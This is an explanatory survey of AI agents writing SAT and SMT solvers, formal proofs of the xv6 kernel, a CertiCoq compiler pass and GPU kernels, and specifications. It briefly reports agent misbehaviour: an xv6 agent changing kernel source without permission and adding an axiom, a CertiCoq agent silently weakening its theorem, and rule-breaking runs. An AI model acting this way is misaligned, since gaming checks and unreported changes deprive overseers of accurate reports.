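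After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues ran their best solvers on the formulas of the 2025 competition, which the agents had never seen. Their top three solved 347, 345 and 344. The competition's gold medallist, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334, and Kissat-public, in second place, solved 331.

### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison was fair in some respects. All the solvers ran on the same machines, and the agents had trained only on the previous year's formulas, which human entrants could also use. The machines were faster than the official ones, on which the winner solved 327 formulas, but the top three ranked in the same order on both.

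But the solver did not compete in the SAT Competition itself. It isn't among the entries plotted in the official results, and its developers made their comparison after the winners were known. Later researchers left it out of their own comparisons because its code is closed. Its lead of 13 formulas in the developers' own tests is good evidence that the solver is strong, but a win in tests run by the organizers would be stronger evidence.

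Yu and colleagues also describe the winners they beat as human-designed, which is at least partly wrong. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that language models had helped optimize AE-Kissat-MAB too. SATLUTION therefore beat another AI-assisted solver, and both solvers built on code that people wrote.

The word "autonomous" in the paper's title also needs qualification, because the agents could not yet run the project by themselves. Yu and colleagues report in the discussion section that the agents often struggled when left entirely alone. The agents wrote most of the code, but people stepped in over wrong answers and memory errors, and chose the higher-level strategy in later stages. People also wrote the programs that checked and scored each new solver.

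### Solvers from scratch for one kind of problem

A year later, Green and colleagues had agents write a new solver for each of 189 families of SAT formulas, rather than improve a general one. A family might contain formulas about graph colouring or circuits. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, had no internet access, and could spend up to two hours of working time on each solver. They could test their code on 80% of a family's formulas, and the researchers kept the rest for the final evaluation.

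On 121 of the 189 families, the new solver beat whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas. Its scores were better by a factor of 12 on average, or 5 when including the time to check certificates. Each solver cost $37 on average.

Many of these gains come from recovering the original problem behind a formula. One family of formulas encodes whether a certain number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver works only with the clauses and may search for a long time, while the specialized solver reconstructs the rook problem and checks whether there are more rooks than rows. The agents took such methods from the existing literature and invented no algorithms, but it would rarely be worth a person's time to write a program for a single family.

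Specialization can also fail badly. On a graph-colouring family, the specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the best general solver because one test formula had its variables renamed and clauses reordered, which the agent had never seen in training. The researchers also tried the approach in five real systems, and the specialists beat the existing tools on new problems in only two, both for checking circuits. They did not in the two program verifiers, CBMC and Kani. These normally skip certificates and reuse work between queries, which the specialists couldn't do.

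A general solver assembled from more than a hundred prototype specialists won what Green and colleagues call the "SAT track" of the 2026 SAT Competition, apparently the ranking for satisfiable formulas only. A different entry, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall and solved 276 formulas, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). The general solver's partial win is still stronger evidence than SATLUTION's result, because the competition's organizers ran the test.

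### Arithmetic, and the value of tuning

Agents wrote the SMT solver primo, about 35,000 lines of code, in roughly a month. They again built around CaDiCaL and followed a rule not to read other solvers' code. With its original settings, primo was weaker than OpenSMT, which won the 2026 SMT competition for this kind of arithmetic. Another AI-written program then searched for better settings.

On the competition's 519 problems, each with a 20-minute limit, the tuned primo solved 504 and OpenSMT solved 502. On the 325 problems that Janota and Jakubův had not used for tuning, primo solved 312 and OpenSMT solved 310. The lead is narrow, and primo was tuned while OpenSMT ran with its default settings. Primo had a clearer advantage in speed, with a 13% better PAR-2 score. On a larger collection with a 30-second limit, primo solved 21 more problems than OpenSMT overall but 23 fewer of the unsatisfiable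 ones.

Agents can also improve established solvers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, had agents read cvc5's code and adjust only its settings. On 2026 competition problems outside the training set, the tuned versions did better than the official version in ten of 13 divisions. A fair comparison between primo and its rivals would therefore require tuning all of them.

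People still directed the work on primo, often picking the next target. They found that the agent "happily ignores" parts of the literature it has been given. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026), which is about a related kind of solver, also describes trust and autonomy as central challenges.

### Why solvers are the easiest part for AI

Solver speed is a clear target for an agent, which can change the code, run it on a few hundred formulas and learn within hours whether the change helped. Nobody can measure the quality of a new logic or library definition that quickly. The agent can also check its solver's answers against those of existing solvers, and two decades of competitions have produced a large public record of code, test problems and descriptions of what worked.

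Certificates matter even more, because they let people use code that nobody has read. One of Green and colleagues' specialist solvers read its input in pieces of 64 kilobytes and dropped a minus sign if it fell on a boundary between pieces. This turned "not p" into "p", so the program solved the wrong formula. The researchers found the bug only when they tried the solver on a family of formulas it wasn't written for and the certificate checker rejected its answer. The same bug in a kernel could have made a false theorem look proved.

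Certificates don't, however, prevent an agent from tailoring a solver to the test formulas, which is why both SATLUTION and the specialists needed problems the agents hadn't seen. An audit of the specialists also found seven rule-breaking runs, which the researchers repeated. Checking can take longer than solving, too. On one family of problems, a specialist was 917 times as fast as its rivals before checking time was included but more than three times slower afterwards, because it quickly wrote proofs that were slow to check. Certificates are also harder to produce for SMT solvers, as LLM2SMT's 285 Lean proofs show. Primo's developers relied on random testing and found that it missed some bugs.

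### A blank page or human code

| Project | Solver code it started from | What the agents made | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2SMT | CaDiCaL | The rest of an SMT solver, from a published algorithm | 3 |
| SATLUTION | Five competition solvers | More than 10,000 lines of changes | 2 |
| Specialists | None | A separate SAT solver for each family | 3, with some of 4 |
| Primo | CaDiCaL | The rest of an SMT solver, from many papers | 3 |

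An agent that edits a champion solver starts with decades of tuning, and even a small improvement can set a record. People also build on existing solvers. The University of Freiburg reports that many competition winners were based on Biere's open-source solvers, for which he received an award in 2026. But each change has to fit a large existing design, and it becomes hard to tell which changes helped. Yu and colleagues could not isolate the effects of their changes.

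An agent that starts from scratch can choose a design to suit the problem, as the rook solver shows. The specialists come closest to grade 4, because people supplied only the formulas, the scoring rule and the certificate formats, and the agents decided how to solve each family. But most specialists handle a single family and don't attempt any others. In LLM2SMT and primo, which must handle a wider range of formulas, human-written code still does the hardest part of the search.

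When a computer can score every attempt, an agent can repeat much of the trial and error behind a good solver. While measuring where primo spent its time, its developers discovered that most numbers were small enough for a much faster representation, and only later found that a 2009 paper had reported the same trick. On this evidence, the worry that good solvers depend on unpublished trial and error looks weak.

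## Building program verifiers, libraries and supporting tools

Before a kernel can check a proof about a program, someone has to turn the program into mathematics. This requires a semantics, a program logic with rules for reasoning about whole programs, and a generator that applies those rules to produce proof conditions. People can prove that a program logic agrees with its semantics, but they can only check the semantics itself by reading and testing it. If the semantics is wrong, every proof built on it is about a machine that differs from the real one.

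### How a verifier produces its conditions

The basic rule concerns assignment. Suppose Q must be true after a program sets x to the value of an expression e. The weakest precondition, written wp, is the least demanding condition beforehand that guarantees Q:

```
wp(x := e, Q)  =  Q with e written in place of x
```

If x := x + 1 has to end with x ≤ 10, the rule gives x + 1 ≤ 10, so x must start at 9 or less.

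For several assignments, the generator starts from the goal and works backwards. This program swaps two numbers without using a third variable:

```
a := a + b
b := a - b
a := a - b
```

Call the starting values A and B. The goal is that a = B and b = A.

```
goal:                    a = B            and  b = A
before the third line:   a - b = B        and  b = A
before the second line:  a - (a - b) = B  and  a - b = A
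      which simplifies to      b = B      and  a - b = A
before the first line:   b = B            and  (a + b) - b = A
      which simplifies to      b = B      and  a = A
```

The last line only says what A and B mean, so the program is correct for all whole numbers.

It is also correct on a processor whose 32-bit numbers wrap around, because the subtractions undo any wrapping in the first line. It is not always correct in C, because the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a verifier for C has to add the condition that a + b does not overflow. The program and the rule are the same in all three cases, but what has to be proved depends on the semantics.

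For a loop, the number of substitutions isn't known in advance, so someone has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that each pass preserves. The generator can then produce conditions that check the invariant, but it can't in general find one.

The assignment rule also fails when two names refer to the same place in memory. If p and q are equal addresses, storing 5 at p also changes the value at q. Separation logic deals with this by tracking which memory locations each piece of code owns. Code that owns only p cannot change a location owned by other code, so anything proved about that location still holds. Concurrent separation logic applies the same idea to threads, and Iris is a widely used version of it built in Rocq.

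### An operating system, down to the hardware

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel (again in the sense of software that controls the machine) has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs on several processor cores at once and has a file system that recovers from power cuts, and nobody designed it with verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe a Rocq proof about the compiled kernel that they produced with Claude Code agents in 102 days, starting from the bare idea.

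Concurrent separation logic usually deals with the threads of a program. MachCSL is a version that deals with the physical parts that share a machine. These include each core, the disk controller, which writes to memory without going through a core, and a power switch that can go off between any two steps of an instruction. A proof can assert ownership of individual registers, including those that control address translation.

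A specification for an ordinary function describes what is true when the function returns, but a processor never finishes, and an interrupt may send it elsewhere before the next instruction. MachCSL therefore uses a different form of specification, based on a weakest precondition for running the processor forever. To prove a function safe, one shows that the processor can run forever from the function's first instruction, assuming it can run forever from the return address. The caller has to prove that assumption.

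A shared counter protected by a lock shows how ownership moves. The lock is a word in memory that is 0 when free and 1 when taken.

1. An invariant says that whenever the word is 0, the lock owns the counter.
2. A core runs an instruction that swaps 1 into the word and reads the old value in one indivisible step.
3. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, and the proof gets nothing. If it was 0, the proof takes ownership of the counter.
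4. The core loads the counter, adds one and stores it. No other core can own the counter, so the proof can treat these three instructions as if nothing else were running.
5. The core writes 0 to the word and returns ownership to the lock.

A final theorem, called adequacy, turns the reasoning about ownership into a plain statement about every possible execution. It also requires a proof that every invariant holds when the machine starts. This requirement exposed a bug in xv6, where two parts of the kernel wrote to the serial port without coordinating. Each part had a valid proof, but both proofs required ownership of the port, so the final theorem could not include both.

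### Where the semantics came from

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a processor model adopted by RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set. The model is written in a language called Sail and describes each instruction in detail, including how the processor fetches and decodes it. They added their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures.

The proof revealed a mistake in the official model. The page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory, and RISC-V hardware can mark an entry to record that a program has used the page. The model wrote this mark back without checking that the entry was still valid, so one core could restore an entry that another had just deleted. The model's developers agreed that this was a bug.

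Tests revealed many more mistakes in the project's own models. The researchers ran 77 short programs on an emulator and, where the hardware allowed, on a physical board and a simulated chip, then checked whether the model could reproduce each result. They found 35 discrepancies. One of the more serious was that the model's disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. Rocq's kernel would still have accepted a proof that relied on that order.

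The memory model is still narrower than the RISC-V standard. It lets a core see some stale values, but it assumes that one core's writes to different addresses take effect in the order the core made them. The standard doesn't require this of every chip, so the theorem doesn't apply to processors that reorder these writes.

### What the xv6 theorem says

The main theorem specifies what may appear on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may output only "hello world" or one of a list of errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers several other commands and certain ways of combining them through files and pipes, across any number of reboots. Its proof covers the kernel and seven user programs, because a bug in the shell or the file system could put the wrong text on the screen.

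The shell also accepts other commands, such as "echo xx > /sh", which overwrites the shell's own program. After any of these commands, the theorem guarantees only that the kernel remains safe, and no longer covers the console. The same is true until the next reboot if the user runs an unverified program in a sandbox, because that program could print a fake prompt.

The theorem limits what the system may do but doesn't guarantee that it will do anything. A machine that never printed a character would satisfy it, so the researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process spying on another.

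Nobody needs to trust the C compiler, because the proof is about the bytes it produced. In one place the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a very large constant, and the proof had to show that this gives the right answer. To understand what the theorem means, a reader has to read 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines of the Sail model, which together make up less than 2% of the development.

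The work uncovered 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in a user program, one in the Sail model, and one in the tool that translates Sail models into Lean.

### What the agents did and what the researchers did

The development has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of them, mostly by converting the processor model and the compiled programs into Rocq, and agents wrote the other 1,266,274. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or fewer. A typical prompt was "finish the consoleintr proof".

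People did their design work in the long prompts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the plan for MachCSL in detail and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. They found the agents effective at proofs but "not at all good" at introducing abstractions. When agents began on the file system, every specification described the raw contents of disk blocks, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. The researchers made the agents introduce abstractions for a file record, a directory and a directory tree, and the agents then completed the proofs. People also had to work out which function should own which piece of shared state.

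Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal. Each time, the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project, including the proof that arbitrary user programs are harmless, succeeded only with the third design. The researchers say they had not fully understood the problem when they set the agents to work.

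Using more agents sometimes helped. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed design for the disk cache. Two other agents then reviewed its documents, and the three passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours, finding new faults each time. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

Some of the agents' failures would have been dangerous without outside checks. While trying to prove that the kernel hands out unused file records correctly, an agent changed the xv6 source code in one attempt to make the proof easier, and added a convenient axiom in another. The agent had no permission to change the official source, and an automatic report of the axioms behind the main theorem revealed the added axiom. The claim about file records turned out to be unprovable because the kernel had a bug.

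Both safeguards missed a subtler problem. Late in the project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the documents of finished subprojects, expecting it to archive all of them, but it replied that crash safety was not finished. The existing theorem was true, so Rocq reported no error. But the theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh disk after every reboot, and therefore did not cover recovery from a crash. An agent had recorded this limitation in a long design document that nobody had read in full.

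Claude subscriptions for the xv6 project cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers. Two people worked on it for 102 days, which is at most about seven person-months, while the seL4 team spent 20.5 person-years on its proof. The two projects proved different theorems, and the xv6 researchers could draw on Iris, the Sail model and earlier work on verified file systems. Even so, agents clearly made a large difference, especially since the xv6 proof works at a level of detail that the researchers say would be prohibitive by hand.

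Maintenance is the clearest example. Any change to the source moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that mention them. The project moved to a new xv6 version 26 times. Of the 25 updates with surviving records, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took about 12 hours.

### One pass of a compiler

Compiler proofs connect two semantics. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, gives a fuller account of the 7,800-line Rocq proof. It concerns CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language, and one step of its work, which gives every intermediate result a name:

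```
f (g x)      becomes      let r = g x in
                          let s = f r in s
```

The theorem is that if the original program finishes with some value, the translated program finishes with a matching one. CertiCoq's developers had already defined both languages and the relation between their values. They had also proved a related transformation correct. That proof took experts several months, and the agent could imitate its 5,294 lines.

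Having a finished proof as a template helped the agent. When Paraskevopoulou first asked it to complete an abandoned human proof of about 1,200 lines, it kept repeating itself without making progress. It succeeded after starting again with instructions to follow the finished proof's structure, though she had to repair two tactics by hand near the end.

The hardest obstacle came from the semantics. The older proof used a count of execution steps to cover programs that run forever as well. This works only if the translated program takes at least as many steps as the original. The agent found a counterexample. A program that applies one variable to another takes three steps before translation and two afterwards, because variable lookups count differently in the two languages.

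The agent did well to find the counterexample but handled it poorly. It removed the bound on steps from the theorem, filled the gap with a zero and continued without reporting the change. The problem became apparent only when the weakened theorem proved useless for the final result. The finished proof covers only terminating programs, and extending it probably requires changing how the languages count steps.

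### Programs for graphics processors

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) try to keep agents almost entirely away from the semantics. Their system verifies GPU kernels (a third meaning of "kernel"), which are small programs that run the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors. The specification is a short reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the aim is to prove that the fast, hardware-specific code computes the same thing.

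Human experts finalize and check three components before any code arrives: a Lean model of the machine, the meaning of each operation, and a translator that turns code into a Lean definition. They also test the operations against real GPUs. Each new program then goes through three stages.

1. Lean checks that no two threads can touch the same data at the same time if at least one of them writes it.
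2. An agent reorganizes the long list of operations into loops and blocks, and proves that this version behaves exactly like the original.
3. Agents prove that the reorganized version computes the same result as the PyTorch program.

The first stage makes the others manageable. Thousands of threads can interleave in too many ways to consider separately, but if threads never interfere between two synchronization points, running them one after another gives the same answer. The second stage gives the proof something to do induction on. If an agent reorganizes the code wrongly, the proof fails, so nobody has to trust the agent.

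Using the model GLM 5.3, LARK verified ten of 12 basic programs in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language. On a harder set of five, it verified all five with Opus 5.5 but only one with GLM 5.3. To test whether LARK would accept bad code, Zhang and colleagues made 42 small changes that broke correct programs, and it rejected all 42. LARK also verified nine of ten programs from widely used AI software. In the tenth, one thread reads a value that another might be overwriting. This fault is harmless because the program discards the value, but no ordinary test would have detected it.

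These theorems have gaps that matter in practice. They treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding or overflow, even though many GPU programs use 16-bit numbers that round heavily. They also assume unlimited memory, so they don't guarantee that a program stays within the memory it was given. LARK could handle nine of the ten programs from real software only after their meaning was changed, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit.

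Agents did write one trusted part, the Lean version of each PyTorch specification. No proof covers it, so people have to read it or test it against PyTorch. The xv6 project has the same risk, because agents wrote the text of its device models.

| Project | Semantics | What the agents built | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | Official processor model, new models of memory and devices | The text of a new program logic and its proofs, to the researchers' design | 3 |
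| CertiCoq | Existing definitions of both languages | The proof for one transformation | 1 |
| LARK | GPU model fixed by experts | Proofs, reorganized programs, Lean versions of specifications | 1, with some of 2 |

MachCSL would have reached grade 4 if the agents had designed it.

### Libraries that others can use

About a fifth of the lines that agents wrote for xv6 (265,349) are not specific to xv6. They include the logic itself, rules for individual RISC-V instructions and a proof that arbitrary user code runs safely. Another team could use them to verify a different RISC-V system. Nobody has yet reported this kind of reuse, so their usefulness to other teams is untested.

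The same test applies on a larger scale to Axiom's Lean version of the Stacks Project. The original has more than 7,000 pages, so the 16 million lines come to roughly 2,000 lines of Lean per page. A reference work has one advantage over the library behind the Fermat proof, because its authors state theorems generally so that others can cite them. But users also need definitions that agree with Mathlib's and names they can find, and a library's size doesn't show whether it has either.

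Agents can also move a library from one proof assistant to another. The lf-lean project translated the 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean. People set one general requirement for every translation, a machine-checked proof that the translated statement matches the original, rather than judging each one separately. This works well for translation because the original defines what counts as correct, but a new library has no original to compare against.

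The agent that built a theorem library from primitive rules alone comes closest to working strictly without human help. Its success suggests that an AI can build a useful mathematical library without starting from existing theorems.

A library about real computers can't be built that way, because facts about hardware don't follow from axioms. For example, RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put its core to sleep. This surprised the xv6 researchers, who had to weaken an invariant to allow for it. An AI without human documentation would have to discover such facts by experiment. It might begin with tests like those on the physical board, but those tests compared the hardware with an existing model.

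### Tools that agents make for their own proving

Agents on the xv6 project also made their own work easier. At the researchers' request, they wrote scripts that update addresses in the proofs after a change to the kernel, so that later updates took less reasoning. One agent that was supposed to speed up proof checking decided to profile Rocq itself. It found operations whose running time grew with the square of the input size and worked out which tactics avoided them.

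The agents also came to depend less on general tactics. Human proof engineers value tactics that search for a proof automatically, even if the search is slow. The agents replaced these tactics with long proofs that spell out every step, because such proofs are faster to check and agents can easily write them. Grade 2 may therefore matter less for agents in one respect, since they have less need of the conveniences that people built for themselves.

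Language models have written the code for whole tools, such as Isabellm, a proof-search program for Isabelle. Isabellm asks a model for proof commands, tries them in Isabelle and keeps the ones that work. It has proved some lemmas that Isabelle's standard automation cannot prove. But the models that wrote it had trouble implementing its most complicated part, which is supposed to fill and repair the gaps in an outlined proof. The first section described tools between agents and provers that were developed through an evolutionary process. Those tools avoid some of this difficulty because changes are kept or discarded according to a measured result.

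### A compiler without a proof

Anthropic's C compiler shows what AI agents can build with tests but no correctness theorem to prove. In early 2026, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote the compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. However, it relied on GCC, the established human-written compiler, for a small part of the x86 start-up code, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC.

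The agents also used GCC as a reference for checking their own compiler. When the Linux build failed, they could compile most files with GCC and a few with their own compiler to find which file caused the failure. They had large collections of test programs as well. This is grade 3 work, like the reimplemented Lean kernels, and it doesn't show how the agents would do with a language that has no compiler yet.

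A proof like CertiCoq's would cover every program, including untested ones. It would also take far more work, because it needs a formal semantics for C, another for each processor, and a correctness argument for each of the compiler's many steps. The xv6 project avoided this work by proving its theorem about one compiled program. The proof therefore needs repair after every recompilation, which is acceptable only because agents do the repairs.

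### Are incompatible semantics the remaining bottleneck?

Galois, a formal methods company, argues that incompatible semantics and disconnected proof frameworks are now the main obstacle. In its view, agents can produce plenty of proofs, but each proof uses its own description of the machine and its own logic, so they don't combine into a proof about a whole system.

The part about disconnected frameworks looks weaker than it would have a year earlier. After finishing their development in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent port all of it to Lean, with far less supervision than the original needed. The port is about half as long and checks about five times as fast. When one of them switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed, because they weren't discussing either system's syntax with the agents. Together with lf-lean, this suggests that moving proofs between proof assistants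 is becoming routine.

Semantics are harder to reconcile. In Sail, "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the Lean translation of the processor model evaluated B anyway, triggering any side effects. The two versions of the model therefore described different processors. The agent discovered this because it was porting a proof that already worked in Rocq.

The CertiCoq and xv6 proofs are both in Rocq, but that isn't enough to combine them into one theorem about a program written in Rocq's language, compiled with CertiCoq and run on xv6. CertiCoq produces C or WebAssembly, while the xv6 theorem starts from RISC-V machine code. Someone would still have to prove a C compiler correct, using definitions that fit both CertiCoq's semantics for C and Sail's for RISC-V. Adding a GPU would be harder still, because LARK assumes that the main computer has put the inputs in the right places in memory, and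 xv6 has no GPU model that could be used to prove this.

Galois is probably right about incompatible semantics, but xv6 shows that the gaps can be closed. Its theorem connects the processor, the disk, the file system and the shell in one logic. Two experts chose that logic and the layers within it, and their agents struggled most with this kind of choice. If agents learn to choose good abstractions, they may also be able to do the large job of reconciling incompatible semantics.

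## Deciding what to prove

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what anyone wanted. This is the specification argument, and it would still apply if kernels had no bugs and agents could prove every true theorem. Some people conclude that verification will always need a person.

The conclusion depends on three claims: that people find it hard to state exactly what they want, that the world is hard to describe in mathematics, and that only a person can do either job. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because a job can be hard for people and still be possible for an AI.

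### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone specifies a sorting function with one condition, that the output is in order:

```
for every list L, no number in sort(L) is larger than the one after it
```

A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of place. The proof takes one line, and any sound kernel will accept it.

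Some obvious repairs still allow useless functions. The table shows what a bad function could return for the input [2, 2, 1] with each added condition.

| Condition added | Output that is still allowed |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in one list also appears in the other | [1, 1, 2] |
| Every number appears equally often in both lists | Only [1, 2, 2] |

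The last condition is the missing one, and it makes the two before it unnecessary. The first and last conditions together allow exactly one output for any list of numbers, because the output must start with every copy of the smallest number, then every copy of the next smallest, and so on.

Even this specification leaves some requirements out. It puts no limit on running time, so a program could satisfy it by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. For 20 numbers, that could mean trying about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The specification also doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first when a program sorts people by surname.

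Real software has gaps of this kind too. The round-trip theorem about the Lean version of zlib doesn't cover the code that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file whose contents are listed as several exabytes makes that code request more memory than the computer has, which crashes the program.

### Can agents formulate the right theorems?

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can decide what to prove about a program. Each task includes a Python file with a short description, working code and tests. The agent has to write a Lean version, state theorems about it and prove them. Each task also has a reference Lean file, which the agent does not see. An AI model drafted these reference files, and people reviewed and corrected them.

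The full benchmark has 884 tasks, but the main results come from a core set of 176, with an hour for each. The researchers measured whether the file compiled, what share of its own theorems the agent had proved, and how well those theorems matched the reference theorems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the match three ratings from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the median to run from 0 to 1.

| System | Files that compiled | Own theorems proved | Match with the reference |
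|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 24% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call without feedback | 31% | 28% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (on a different selection of tasks) | 21% | 4% | 0.156 |
| Leanstral v2 | 29% | 7% | 0.058 |

Miranda and colleagues conclude that formulating theorems is a bottleneck at least as severe as finding proofs. Their overall score is the cube root of the three measures multiplied together, so one can work out what an agent would gain by fixing one weakness completely. For Codex:

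```
actual score:                         ∛(1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102) = 0.29
if it had proved all its theorems:    ∛(1.000 × 1.000 × 0.102) = 0.47
if its theorems had matched fully:    ∛(1.000 × 0.237 × 1.000) = 0.62
```

Better theorems would help Codex more than better proofs would. The two would help Claude Code almost equally, and better proofs would help Gemini more.

The match figures are less reliable than the others. They are estimates by a single language model, which was also one of the systems tested. When the researchers had a different model rate theorems that five people had also labelled, its ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.61 with the human labels. Only about 57% of the reference theorems had complete proofs, so some of them may be faulty. An agent can also state true and useful theorems that the curators didn't choose.

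Some agents' theorems are poor by any standard, though. Stanford's web page introducing the *VeriBench* benchmark gives the example of a Python program that adds two integers. One candidate Lean file defines its function as Lean's built-in addition for natural numbers, and the page labels it "Compiles, but shallow". The file also leaves out negative numbers, which the Python program accepts.

### Half of the human specifications were wrong

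An audit of an older benchmark, CLEVER, suggests that when an agent's specification matches the reference poorly, the error may be in the reference. CLEVER has 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written Lean specification. An agent reads the description, writes its own specification, and must then prove it equivalent to the human one. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to three agents and let them report when they thought an equivalence was impossible to prove, and why.

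The agents often attributed the problem to the human specification, and they were usually right. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

Most of the faults, 48 of the 80, were slips in writing Lean. Fifteen specifications had "and" where they needed "implies". Suppose the specification of the earlier function for finding the largest number in a list should include this condition:

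```
intended:  if L is not empty, then largest(L) is in L
written:   L is not empty, and largest(L) is in L
```

The two look similar, but the written version is false for the empty list whatever the function returns, so no function can satisfy it. Another 12 specifications had symbols grouped wrongly, and in 21 the author had misunderstood the English description. Two problems could not be solved without settling famous open questions, one of them the Collatz conjecture.

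The agents' own specifications look much better than the benchmark's scoring suggests:

| System | Specifications judged valid, of 161 | Proved equivalent to the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 |

These totals count a problem if any of the agent's attempts succeeded, and Claude had an extra round of attempts on the problems it had not yet matched. The middle column is weaker evidence than the 80 faults, because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable, but CLEVER's developers confirmed only the verdicts about their benchmark.

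Faulty references explain only part of the gap. On the 80 problems where the human specification was sound, Claude produced a valid specification for 78 but an equivalent one for only 65. The rest differed mostly because Claude interpreted the English differently, often for unusual inputs. If a description doesn't mention the empty list, one author may leave the result open while another requires zero. The researchers asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of each of 105 unmatched problems. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them matched.

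Once Claude had an interpretation of a problem that it could defend, it could usually solve the problem. For 151 of the 157 problems without broken fixed parts, it wrote a valid specification and a program, and proved that the program met the specification. These are short, single-function problems, far simpler than an operating system.

The audit supports the claim that intent is hard to state, but it weakens the argument that people should therefore be the ones to state it. People wrote the benchmark's specifications and got half of them wrong. A team like seL4's would probably take more care, since its project depends on the specification, but expertise doesn't remove the problem.

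Real projects have no reference specification. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which agents study a codebase, decide what to specify, and prove theorems in Lean, with "near-zero" human involvement. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot's software. The bugs are better evidence than the theorems, because a developer can reproduce a bug without trusting anyone's specification, whereas many of the theorems could be as shallow as the one about addition. With so little human involvement, people also have little chance to review what the theorems mean.

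### Did OpenAI answer the Navier–Stokes question?

Mathematicians usually agree on what their problems mean, but a theorem from September 2026 shows that they can still disagree about which statement captures a question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, they are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u  =  ν∇²u − ∇p + f
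            ∇·u =  0
```

The old question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. To make this precise, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them concern fluid that fills all of space. Leaving out technical conditions, they are:

- **A:** With no outside force, every smooth initial flow stays smooth forever.
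- **C:** For some smooth initial flow and some smooth outside force, no solution stays smooth forever.

B and D are the corresponding statements for a flow that repeats periodically in space.

A and C could both be true, because A covers only the case f = 0, while C allows any smooth force. This would happen if fluids broke down only under certain external forces. A proof of C would therefore count as a solution under the official rules without settling whether a fluid can break down with no external force.

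OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. OpenAI's agents found the proof and then formalized it in Lean. In the proof's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The example needs the force because the fluid would otherwise stay at rest. OpenAI's researchers had given A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so people chose the statements and the agents found out which could be proved.

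Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, treats the question as answered. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved," he told Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Other accounts emphasize the force more. Scientific American calls it the "often-ignored piece" of the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls it the crux, and says OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize suggests that the company doubts its result meets the formal criteria.

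That inference is weak. OpenAI states plainly that its theorem resolves the prize problem, and says it published to report on its models' progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted soon after the announcement that the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof, but the institute waits before judging a proof, so this was not a rejection. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had so far learned little from it.

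The disagreement is about whether C is the question people cared about, which a proof checker can't settle. OpenAI's theorem answers the official problem if the Lean statement is a faithful version of C or D. Quanta Magazine describes checking this as the crucial step that people must still do. Whether a fluid can break down by itself remains an open question.

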